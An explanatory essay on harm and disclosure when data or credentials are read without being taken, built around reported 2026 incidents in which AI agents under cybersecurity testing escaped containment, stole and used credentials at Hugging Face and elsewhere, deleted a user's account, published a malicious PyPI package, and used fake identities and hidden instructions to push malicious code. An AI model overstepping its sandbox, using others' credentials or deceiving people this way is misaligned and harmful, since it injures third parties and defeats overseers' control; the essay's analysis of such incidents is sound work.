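# Harm and disclosure when AI systems read data or credentials without taking or destroying them

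## What does it mean to read data without taking it?

An access-only incident is an event in which a system reads, or could read, data or credentials without permission, but nothing is known to have been copied out, changed or destroyed. AI agents caused several in 2026. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action (run a command, open a web page, query a database) and ordinary software carries it out. Some agents, most of them under test, got into the systems of real organisations and read what they found there. The classification depends partly on the available evidence, so an incident can no longer count as access-only if someone later discovers that data or credentials were copied out, changed or destroyed.

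In these cases, the developer is the company that built the model, and the affected party is the organisation or person whose system or data the model reached.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security protects three properties of data, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out for federal agencies in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). Confidentiality means that people see or disclose information only as authorised. Integrity means that nobody improperly modifies or destroys it. Availability means that people who need it can get it reliably and in time. Reading data without permission breaches confidentiality but leaves integrity and availability intact. For example, a payroll file that a stranger has read is still correct, and staff can still open it.

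Confidentiality, integrity and availability can matter to very different degrees for the same data. NIST gives the example of public information on a web server, which has no confidentiality to lose, although altering it could do moderate damage. A police force's most sensitive investigative files rate high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. A company that announces "nothing altered, all services running" has addressed integrity and availability but not confidentiality, which matters most for data like the police files.

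Official definitions mostly treat confidentiality as lost once an intruder has viewed data, even if the information never gets out to the world. NIST's glossary page *confidentiality* collects the definitions used across the institute's publications. One is the ability to protect data so that unauthorised parties cannot view them. Another, from the US security rule for health data, requires that data not be "made available or disclosed to unauthorized persons or processes". "Processes" includes software, so no human has to see the data, and "made available" covers data that an intruder could have opened but didn't. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, also counts reading as a violation, alongside copying and transmitting.

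Only permission separates a breach from ordinary use. *Data Confidentiality*, a NIST guide to handling breaches (Fisher, Craft and colleagues, 2024), points out that all data exist for some people or systems to access, and that access becomes a breach only when the wrong person or system has it.

### Six steps an intruder can take

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods grouped under fifteen goals. Getting into a network, obtaining passwords, gathering data, getting data out and doing damage are separate goals in the catalogue. Six steps are enough to examine what reading does. The examples below all concern one online shop.

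| Step | Example | Property lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a system | The intruder gets into the shop's server through an administration page that has no password, and opens nothing | None, or confidentiality if "made available" is enough |
| Read | The intruder opens the list of customers' orders | Confidentiality |
| Copy out | The intruder sends the list to a storage account elsewhere | Confidentiality |
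| Use a credential | The intruder finds a key on the server and opens the shop's backup archive with it | Depends on what the key opens |
| Change | The intruder alters the price of an item | Integrity |
| Destroy | The intruder deletes the order database | Integrity and availability |

The order of these steps can vary. An intruder who finds a working password on a public web page uses the credential first and reaches the system with it. The following sections classify each incident by the steps that took place, however the company described them.

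Copying data out of a system is called exfiltration. *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, uses NIST's definition, the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". According to MITRE, intruders exfiltrate data after collecting it, often compressing or encrypting it before sending it out over a channel of their own. The line between reading data and copying it out is fairly clear for a person at a keyboard, but much less clear for credentials and for AI agents.

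### Credentials and rotation

A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act as its owner. An API key is a long string that a program sends to another company's service to identify which customer is making the request (an API is the interface through which programs use the service). A session token is issued by a website after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again at every click. A signing key is a secret used, for example, by a software publisher to mark its releases as genuine. Anyone else who has the key can produce marks that customers' computers will accept.

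Many credentials work like cash. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, an internet standard, define a "bearer token" as one that any party in possession can use in any way that any other party in possession can. The holder proves nothing further. The sample token in their text is fifteen characters long, and an intruder who has read those fifteen characters has the token. The thing under protection is a piece of knowledge, so there is no way to look at it and leave it behind. (Some systems do ask for more. If the caller must also prove possession of a separate cryptographic key, a copied token opens nothing by itself.)

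How serious it is to read a credential depends on what it gives access to. NIST requires agencies to protect password files and key material at the level of the most sensitive user information on the system, even though a password file contains nothing of interest in itself.

The remedy is rotation, in which the owner issues a new credential and cancels the old one so that a copy no longer works. Both steps are necessary because issuing a new credential doesn't stop the old one from working. Deleting the file that held the credential doesn't stop it either. *Secret leakage risks*, documentation from the code-hosting platform GitHub, explains that a credential removed from the current version of a code repository stays in the repository's history and spreads to backups, build logs and forks (copies made by other people). In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen and Zhang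 (2026) studied add-on packages for AI agents and found that developers had removed secrets from 107 original repositories, but the secrets remained in more than 50 forks.

Cancelling an exposed credential can be very easy. Anyone who finds one of several kinds of exposed GitHub token, including one that belongs to someone else, can submit it without logging in, and GitHub then revokes it automatically. GitHub (2026) explained this in March, when it extended the existing service to more kinds of token. Anyone who has the token string can therefore cancel the token as well as use it.

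Some credentials also expire on their own. The sample token in the standard by Jones and Hardt expires after 3,600 seconds, although it comes with a second token for obtaining new ones. Others last until somebody cancels them, and earlier research on public code found many leaked keys still valid long after they had appeared. Until a credential expires, only rotation ends an intruder's possession of it, and rotation cannot undo whatever the intruder has already opened.

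Owners therefore have good reason to replace credentials when they suspect unauthorised access, without waiting for proof of misuse. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected unauthorised access to secrets that its users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised those affected to replace them. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) note in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that this disclosure does not establish that anyone took or abused every one of those secrets, but the advice was sound without that proof.

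### How an AI agent reads

A language model cannot open a file. It takes in text and produces text, and everything else is the work of software around it. The documentation page Anthropic's *How tool use works* (Anthropic is the developer of the Claude models) describes the cycle for the commonest kind of tool:

1. An application sends the model a task and a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model produces a structured request, for example to run a certain command.
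3. The application runs the command.
4. The application sends the model a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's reply and the output of the command.
5. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

An agent reads a file by having the contents added to its context, the text the model processes. The contents stay there because each new request includes the earlier ones, unless the application trims them. The strongest models mostly run on the computers of their developer or of another company that provides access to them. So when an agent using one of these models reads a file on somebody else's server, the contents must reach the provider's machines before the model can process them.

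Taken literally, NIST's definition of exfiltration already covers reading by a remote agent, because the information has moved from the owner's system to one the owner does not control. The table uses "copy out" more narrowly, to mean a further transfer beyond what reading itself requires. An incident with a remote agent is access-only if no such further transfer is known. Even an access-only incident involves some copying, unless the agent's model runs on the affected party's own hardware.

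An AI agent's work usually leaves a transcript, a stored record of the model's reasoning, its actions and everything its tools returned, word for word. A human intruder's screen also holds a copy of the data for a while, but after closing the window the person remembers only a little of it. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, point out that providers may retain, log or cache the material in such transcripts even where they do not train on it, and that consumer services may train on users' content unless the user opts out.

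An agent can also read secrets without looking for them. Xia and Park describe a routine debugging command that listed the programs running on a machine. One entry included a full cloud key, which stayed in the transcript through every later step. Chen and Zhang traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities in their sample to debugging messages of this sort, because agent software feeds whatever a program prints straight into the model's context.

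Transcripts can last a long time, and others read them later. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million of them for signs that its models had reached the open internet, and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In August the search found an incident from January, so the record had survived for about seven months. Anthropic used its own models in the review, so software read the affected parties' data again to find out what had happened to them. This is hard to avoid because the transcript is also the evidence.

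### One key in one configuration file

Most of the agents in the 2026 cases were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, which tests how well a model can break into computers. In a common type called "capture the flag", testers hide a piece of secret text on a practice machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no uncontrolled path to the internet or the developer's other systems. Developers switch off some of the safeguards used in released models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so they can measure the model's full capabilities and design the safeguards accordingly. OpenAI's technical report on the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) both give this reason, and Anthropic's report adds that the practice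 is safe only if the containment works.

Suppose that it doesn't. The sandbox has an opening to the internet that nobody noticed, and an agent gets through it to a real company's server. There it runs a command that prints a configuration file, a short text file of settings that a program loads when it starts. One line of the file is an API key for the company's cloud storage. The agent never uses the key. It makes forty more requests to the model, fails to find its flag and stops. The key is now, or may be, in all of these places:

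1. The configuration file, along with any backups and old versions the company already had.
2. The company's own logs, if its server records the content of what it sends out.
3. The test machine in the sandbox, as saved command output, until someone wipes it. This machine may belong to an outside testing firm.
4. The agent software's conversation history, from which it builds each new request.
5. The memory of the provider's computers, where the key arrives afresh with each of the forty requests. It may stay in a cache as well, since providers save the processed opening of a long conversation to avoid repeating the work.
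6. The stored transcript, the provider's request logs, and the backups of both.
7. Anything the model wrote that repeats the key, such as its reasoning, a script, or a note in a memory store for later sessions.
8. Copies that reviewers make: an excerpt in an incident ticket, or a set of transcripts for an outside evaluator.
9. A training set, if the developer trains on the transcript, and conceivably the resulting model, since models sometimes reproduce secrets from their training data.

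Much of this list follows Kenney and colleagues, who say that a key that enters a model's context spreads to conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. They work for a company that sells a product to address this problem, and their list is a threat analysis, with no count of how often each copy occurs. But the central part of the list, the conversation history and the repeated sending, doesn't depend on their account, because it follows directly from the cycle in Anthropic's documentation.

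Searching for the copies is unreliable. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial agent sessions and tested several ways of removing them before the text reached the provider. Replacing recognisable keys with placeholders left 23.5% of the credentials recoverable, because some were split across the text or buried in longer strings. Their own, more elaborate tool missed none in the same test, though they do not promise it will catch everything. A developer searching old transcripts for a stranger's key has at least as hard a job, because it may not know what the key looks like.

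With a key, none of this has to succeed, because the company can rotate the key once and make every copy useless, including those nobody found. But the company must first learn that something read the key, and in this example it has noticed nothing.

There is no equivalent remedy for the rest of what an agent reads. If the same server had held a list of customers and their addresses, that list would have gone to most of the same places, and the company could not issue its customers new addresses. According to Fisher and colleagues, an organisation can roll tampered data back to an earlier version, but no procedure undoes a loss of confidentiality, because nobody can guarantee to get every copy back. The developer can delete its transcripts, but the affected party has only the developer's word that it found them all.

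## What did AI agents access in the 2026 incidents?

From July 2026 onwards, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed six incidents in which agents under test acted against real organisations or people. None of the six was access-only as a whole. In five of them agents copied data out, changed something or did both, and in the sixth an agent tried to get malicious code into other people's software. But several of the incidents touched more than one party, and a few of those parties lost nothing beyond the secrecy of their data, as far as anyone has reported. (Anthropic refers to incidents at other companies as well.)

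### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's users can publish their models and datasets or keep them private. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models got into the computers that process those datasets. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which carried out most of the attack, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a shared board, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. About 700 of them joined the attack.

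Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

The intrusion began on 10 July, when an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes on the platform, and posted them on the message board. At 04:38 UTC the next morning, one of Hugging Face's production servers (the machines that serve real customers) returned its internal settings, including credentials, to an agent. By 05:04, live credentials for Hugging Face's own systems were also on the board. The first confirmed command on one of the company's machines came at 16:07 that day. OpenAI reports that the agents then needed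 less than 13 hours to get from one small foothold to administrator-level access on several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

By the end they had run code on 41 production machines and taken full control of at least one. They had also collected a great many credentials:

- credentials for the production database
- three kinds of token for the company's internal messaging platform
- a private key to its code repositories
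- keys to its cloud accounts
- a key to its VPN, the private network through which staff reach internal systems
- dozens of keys to other companies' services

The agents used several of these credentials. With the VPN key, they enrolled an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network. From there they reached 181 devices, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of what Hugging Face released in July. They also obtained a signing key and made tokens that Hugging Face's storage service accepted as genuine. OpenAI reports that agents confirmed the messaging tokens worked and that they accessed the platform, but it does not mention them reading staff messages.

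As for customers, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to the tests the agents were taking. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. In some of the cases OpenAI lists, agents only read data. One agent, for example, used a stolen credential to read ten protected rows of a model-evaluation dataset, and OpenAI reports nothing further about those rows. Others downloaded private test files, the largest 731 MB.

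OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one agent also copied a small subset of rows from private evaluation data into a public dataset. This kind of copying is worse than a download to an intruder's own machine, because anyone on the internet could have opened the rows while they were there.

The agents probably copied a small part of an internal Hugging Face database to a dataset that was then open to the public. According to noze, they read the database but never wrote to it, and network logs rule out bulk extraction. But OpenAI's report, which came out a month later, describes a program the agents had placed on Hugging Face's servers that uploaded limited database results to the public dataset. These results seem likely to have come from the same database.

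The agents downloaded four private source code repositories, one with its full version history, and took encrypted data from the company's cloud environment. OpenAI's summary refers to "limited private data", while the timeline in its technical report describes the transfer from the cloud as "large-scale exfiltration". Both descriptions could be fair, since neither includes a figure for the total, but they leave very different impressions.

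On 13 July the agents used a stolen key to modify a private source repository. They opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the main code), which triggered the automated process that runs on new code. The request was then closed and the branch containing the change was deleted, and the altered code never reached a release. According to noze, Hugging Face's own review had found no unauthorised changes or branches. OpenAI's later account is more specific, and if it is right, integrity was lost briefly, with no known effect on anyone who uses Hugging Face's software. The agents also changed connected clusters by starting their own programs there, with wide powers over the underlying machines.

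Nobody has reported that the agents destroyed anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, pointed out that every destructive cloud command the agents issued was a dry run, which simulates a command without carrying it out.

### What Hugging Face had to revoke and rebuild

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it checked that its published software packages were clean. The repairs were extensive all the same. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reports that it:

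1. closed the weaknesses through which the agents had got in;
2. removed the agents' footholds from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines;
3. revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens;
4. began replacing other secrets as a precaution;
5. put stricter controls on what may run on its clusters;
6. changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

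It also brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

Much of this work would have been necessary even if the agents had only read data, because Hugging Face would still have had to replace the keys. The advice to users also made work for people who had probably lost nothing, since they had to put new tokens into any programs that used the old ones.

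On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, so the agents' copies of those two no longer worked.

### Other accounts, and OpenAI's own systems

The agents also accessed four accounts on four other services during the attack, according to OpenAI (2026). They used one to relay their traffic and another for storage. They accessed the other two "in a read-only manner" and did not use them to compromise Hugging Face.

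The relay appears to have been an application on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer was running a security test there that anyone on the internet could reach. An agent took control of the customer's container (the isolated space in which the program ran), searched it for earlier test results, found nothing helpful, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal said that the flaw was in the customer's code and that its platform "was not compromised in any way". That matters mostly to Modal's other customers, since the agent did take over this customer's container.

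The storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. An agent found the user's leaked credentials in a public archive of pasted text. From 9 to 13 July, the agents kept tools, other people's stolen credentials and the results of their requests in the account, and one agent added a new label to an existing repository. OpenAI found no evidence of any effect on Organization 1 beyond the use of this account. The agents mostly added data to the account rather than taking data from it, so the account holder may have lost no secrets.

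The two read-only accounts come closest to access-only cases in these disclosures. The agents used exposed credentials to get in, but the definition allows that as long as no copying out, change or destruction is known. Outsiders can't judge how much the owners lost, because OpenAI did not identify the services or the accounts' contents, which could range from nothing to a mailbox full of contracts.

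OpenAI says its models accessed "a few accounts" in other evaluations, but again gives little detail. More is known about an earlier episode on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated research workload found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens, created a repository with them, and set up a small web application on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack.

On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's own research systems also read 956 secrets from the service where the company stores its credentials. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the events at Hugging Face. The agents used some of the secrets to create new network entry points, which potentially exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI rebuilt the affected cluster and its storage, and reports no effect on customer data or its products.

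### Anthropic's four incidents

In each of Anthropic's incidents, a single instance of a Claude model was looking for a hidden flag in a practice exercise. The prompt incorrectly stated that the model had no internet access. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most visible damage to individuals. Its exercise involved a fictional company with nearly the same name as a real one. In four separate runs the model failed to find the flag, came across the real company's live web application and attacked that. Anthropic reported in July that these runs had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its later assessment gives more detail about the run with the most aggressive actions, in which the model:

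1. downloaded the email addresses of all the users, of whom it counted 433;
2. read user data and found secrets there;
3. deleted a user's account and pulled users' chat histories;
4. lost access when the server side of the application stopped responding.

The deletion is the only known destruction of an outside party's data in the six incidents. Anthropic lists it as fact in its timeline, but when researchers questioned the model in a replay of the run, it answered that its request had likely deleted a real user's record. Anthropic doesn't explain why the application stopped responding, so it is unclear whether the model also temporarily interrupted service for other users. The affected company can perhaps restore the deleted account from a backup, but it can do nothing about the chat histories.

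Claude Mythos 5 affected companies it hadn't targeted when it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. It expected the fictional company in its exercise to install the package. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. At one vendor, the package sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database. Anthropic doesn't list what the model read there. The incident went beyond access because the package had already sent credentials out of the vendor's system.

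The same model had also tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency so it could pay for a phone number. It got no money.

An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down after 24 hours, as its operators had configured it to. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses looking for the machine and mistook unrelated companies' systems for targets meant for other contestants. It used access tokens and passwords to break into one of these systems, downloaded files and inserted a remote-control script. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company. The script is a small change, but the owner has to find and remove it because whoever controls it can issue commands again later.

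The earliest incident happened in January and involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried to give up the task but couldn't because of a fault in the test software. It then got into a third party's machine, found a password in a file, and used it to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to get into, and read personal information about one person connected with the owner. Anthropic mentions no downloaded files. If the model hadn't changed the settings, this would have been a quite serious access-only incident.

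### The UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, AISI compared two cybersecurity exercises across seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to escape containment.

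That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code, and it left hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems might read them. An agent also posted public offers to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and some later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

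These attempts failed, and AISI has identified no real-world harm, though it reports that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. For example, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. Most of this activity took place on GitHub, which worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had interacted with.

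The six steps fit this case badly. AISI's account mentions no agent reading an outside party's private data. The agent tried to go straight to changing other people's software by deceiving them, and the table, which is built around data and credentials, has no step for deception. Someone who asked only whether data had leaked would conclude that little had happened.

### How many were access-only?

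The table sorts the acts against each outside party by type. A dash means that no published account reports the act, though it may still have happened.

| Outside party | Reach | Read | Copy out | Use a credential | Change | Destroy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face and its customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Modal's customer (relay) | Yes | Yes | – | Unclear | Yes | – |
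| Organization 1's user (storage) | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Holders of two other accounts | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Company attacked by Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Security vendor whose scanner leaked credentials to Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Other 14 systems that ran Mythos 5's package | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Company attacked by the internal research model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
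| Third party attacked by the early Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Open-source project in AISI's tests | – | – | – | – | Tried | – |

(The entry for Modal's customer is unclear because OpenAI's July statement counts the relay among accounts opened with exposed credentials, while its technical report describes an application that asked for no login. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 extracted credentials, without making clear whether it used them.)

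None of the six incidents was access-only as a whole. If each affected party is counted separately, the holders of the two read-only accounts qualify. The 14 systems that ran the package from Mythos 5 and have no reported losses also qualify on a literal reading of the definition, although systems built to run suspicious software are not typical victims. The larger incidents also included single acts of reading, such as the reading of ten protected rows at Hugging Face and of one person's information on the machine that the early Opus 4.6 entered.

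Credentials are a major reason so few intrusions stopped at reading. At Hugging Face, and in three of Anthropic's four incidents, a model obtained a password, key or token and used it to go further. In the January case, one line in one file was enough. An incident that is access-only when first noticed may therefore be an early-stage intrusion if the agent read a credential.

The count may also understate access-only incidents. Anthropic's wide search of its transcripts found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", and OpenAI wrote in July that it had identified no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Neither statement rules out milder cases, such as an agent that opened one file and went no further. OpenAI's "few accounts" in other evaluations may be such cases. Access-only incidents could be the most common kind and still rarely appear among those that companies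 describe in detail.

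## Is anyone harmed if data are only read?

Suppose an agent gets into a company's server, opens one file, finds nothing it can use and leaves. Nobody at the company notices, and nobody ever acts on what was in the file. Most people would say this shouldn't have happened, but it is much harder to name anyone who is worse off.

The answer matters in court. Citron and Solove (2021) point out in *Privacy Harms* that in most lawsuits over contracts or civil wrongs, the people suing must show that they suffered harm. The answer also matters when a company announces "no known harm", because the company is relying on some idea of harm, usually without explaining it.

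### Setbacks and trespasses

The most influential modern definition of harm comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984). On this definition, people have an interest in something if they gain when it does well and lose when it does badly. To harm people, in the sense that matters for law, is to set back their interests and wrong them in doing so. A baker who wins a rival's customers with better bread sets back the rival's interests but wrongs nobody. The usual way to identify a setback is to compare how the interest stands after the act with how it would have stood without it.

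By that test the agent harmed nobody, because the company has the same money, customers and reputation it would have had if the agent had never arrived.

The company was unharmed because the reading had no consequences, not because the company failed to notice it. Feinberg thought people could be harmed without ever learning of it, for example if a libel made strangers in a distant part of the country scorn them. Likewise, a competitor could read a company's sealed bid, offer slightly less and win the contract, and the company might always believe it had lost fairly.

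Whether reading data harms anyone also depends on which interests count. A trade secret loses value once an outsider knows it, even before the outsider uses it, but a staff lunch menu does not. One could also suppose that everyone has an interest in keeping strangers out of their files, whatever the files contain. Every unauthorised reading would then be harmful by definition, and we could no longer tell from the word "harm" what anyone had lost.

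Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher of law, thinks it is a mistake to look for a loss when judging whether someone has been wronged. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), he imagines letting himself into your home while you are out and napping in your bed. He doesn't damage the lock, he brings his own sheets, and he wears a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas. You never find out. The nap does you no harm by any ordinary standard, but the act itself wrongs you, whatever its effects, because it is up to you who uses your bed.

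A defender of Feinberg can reply that if people were generally free to nap in other people's beds, everyone would be less secure, so a ban on naps prevents harm. That may well justify the ban, but it doesn't explain why you in particular have a complaint about this nap, which made nobody less secure.

Ripstein's nap example closely matches the case of an agent that enters a server and leaves no trace. It fits some of the other reading in the 2026 incidents less well. The agent that found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset did not enter anything belonging to those users by reading them. On Ripstein's view, the trespass seems to begin when an agent uses such a credential to get into somebody's account, but the credential's owner was already at risk when the agent read it.

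### Is exposure to a risk already a harm?

That owner was at risk because somebody might use the credential. Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that exposing people to a risk harms them even if the feared outcome never happens.

Suppose AI agents read the cloud storage keys of 1,000 companies, and each company then faces a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody will find a copy of its key and do $2 million of damage. Each company's expected loss is $2,000 (0.001 × $2,000,000), and an insurer would want at least that much to take on the risk. So each company seems to have lost something before anybody has used its key.

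But suppose the danger then passes. One company has suffered the $2 million loss and the other 999 have suffered nothing. If the exposure was a harm on top of the damage, the total harm is $4 million, although only $2 million is missing from anybody's accounts. (A court could avoid paying twice by deducting one payment from the other. It would still be paying 999 companies for a loss that never came.)

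In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a case in which Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices the car. Rowe thinks it plausible that Beth wrongs Adam, but treats whether the risk also harmed him as a further question. In *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, Scheuerman argues that risk alone isn't a harm because it doesn't set back an interest.

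Lex Loci (2013), a student law journal, describes a more abstract objection from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. In a deterministic world, someone with full information would know from the start which exposures would lead to injury. Anyone whose exposure would not lead to injury would suffer no setback, and the "risk" would only reflect our ignorance. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if outcomes are the only kind of harm that deserves compensation, which is the point in dispute.

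John Stuart Mill's harm principle, as Tahzib describes it in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, lets the state interfere with conduct that harms others or risks harming them. So a state that follows Mill can forbid agents to read other people's keys without deciding whether the reading itself does harm. A company that has just learned of an exposed key also has to act on the risk, because it doesn't yet know the outcome. The two sides disagree only later, if it turns out that nobody used the key.

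### A database opened but not read

If the data are about people, a separate question is whether those people have lost any privacy. Philosophers disagree about whether they have when a stranger gets into a database but looks at none of the records, which is a common case in security.

On the control account, privacy is control over information about yourself, so you lose some as soon as a database containing that information is open to a stranger. On the access account, you lose privacy only when somebody actually sees the information. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the access account with a story about a diary. You leave your diary in a café, come back half an hour later, and find it on a stranger's table. You panic, then feel relieved when the stranger explains that she picked it up to keep it safe and hasn't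 opened it. You had no control over the diary for half an hour, but Macnish thinks your privacy is intact, and your relief suggests that you agree.

Julie Inness, whom Macnish treats as the most thorough defender of the control account, has a different test case. A peeping Tom looks in at your bedroom window, but you hide under the bed before he sees you. On the access account, he has only threatened your privacy. Inness finds this absurd because she thinks the violation is that you had to hide in a place you should control. Macnish replies that the man did see into a private space, and that everyday talk of "invading" privacy is too loose to settle the matter. His first point is stronger than his second, but applying it to a database seems to lead back to the same disagreement, because an intruder who has opened the database but no records is inside a private space and has learned nothing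 about anyone in it.

Macnish thinks that losing control can be harmful. In another version of the story, the stranger hasn't read the diary but guesses that it contains something scandalous, pretends to have read it, and demands £100,000. You have lost no privacy, but you are much worse off than if she had read every page and kept quiet. Whoever holds the diary also stands to gain by selling it, and you would be the one harmed, so you have good reason to feel vulnerable.

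That last argument is weaker for most of the 2026 incidents, because a large AI developer has little to gain from blackmailing a stranger with its test transcripts. But the developer still decides how long to keep the transcripts and who may open them, and the people described in them have no say.

NIST's health-data definition, under which data must not be "made available" to unauthorised people or processes, fits the control account of privacy. The difference between the control and access accounts matters especially for agents because an agent can copy far more than it reads. The agent that downloaded the 731 MB test file from Hugging Face almost certainly never had all of it in its context, because the file would have been far too large. If a file like that held medical records, every patient would have lost control of their records, but on the access account only the patients whose records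 the agent printed would have lost any privacy.

(There are versions of the control account that avoid this result. Asgarinia compares the access account with "source control", on which, roughly, you keep your privacy as long as no information about you flows to others except from you, and concludes that the two give the same verdict in every case. If that's right, the disagreement is with the older and simpler idea of control, which is also the one that security definitions tend to use.)

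### Feeling watched, and having information used against you

In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, law professor Ryan Calo (2011) sorts nearly all privacy harms into two categories. Subjective harm is the anxiety or embarrassment of believing that someone is watching you or has seen your records against your wishes. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about you against you, as in identity theft. Calo compares subjective harm to assault, which in law is the fear of unwanted contact, and objective harm to battery, which is the contact itself.

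Subjective harm can occur long after the data are read. A person who learns in August that somebody read her messages in January suffers this harm in August. It can also occur when nobody read the messages, because believing that somebody did is enough to cause it.

Calo finds no privacy harm of either kind if the victim never finds out and nobody uses the data. He doesn't count the risk of harm, because a risk of harm is not itself a harm. On this view, telling customers about a breach causes a harm that silence would have avoided. Calo acknowledges this but still defends notification, because it deters carelessness and lets people protect themselves.

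Calo applies the same reasoning to the hidden peeping Tom. People who hear the story know about him and imagine how the victim would feel, but the victim in the story feels nothing. To test this, Calo imagines a telescope that shows the private lives of beings on a distant planet whom the viewer can never affect, and reports not being troubled by it. But this example removes every way in which the watching could matter to the watched, whereas a company's server is on the same internet as everyone who might want its data. The example also doesn't count against Ripstein, since Calo accepts that a person can violate someone's privacy without causing a privacy harm.

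Calo's scheme covers only information about particular people. Much of what agents read in the 2026 incidents was keys, source code and test data. Reading a company's source code causes no privacy harm in Calo's sense, even if it badly damages the company.

Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, also law professors, use much wider categories. Besides physical, economic, reputational and psychological harms, they include discrimination, damage to relationships, and harms to autonomy, among them the loss of control over one's own data. Under these categories, a person can suffer a privacy harm from an exposed database before anyone misuses it. They also argue that courts often shouldn't require plaintiffs to show harm. If a lawsuit exists to deter companies from handling data badly, it doesn't matter whether this particular plaintiff suffered. That seems a better way to deal with unnoticed reading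 than broadening the definition of harm to cover it.

### Does it count if only a machine reads the data?

The first reader in the 2026 incidents was a program, which is decisive under an older argument. In December 2005, Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, defended the National Security Agency's warrantless interception of communications. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, Posner (2005) wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. Computers searched the messages for names, addresses and phone numbers, and intelligence officers read only what the search picked out, so no person saw most of the private messages.

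In testimony for Congress titled *How to Make Warrantless Electronic Surveillance Accountable Without Endangering National Security*, Posner (2006) said that people dislike eavesdropping mainly because they fear what strangers might do with the information. Posner proposed punishing any use of the information outside national security.

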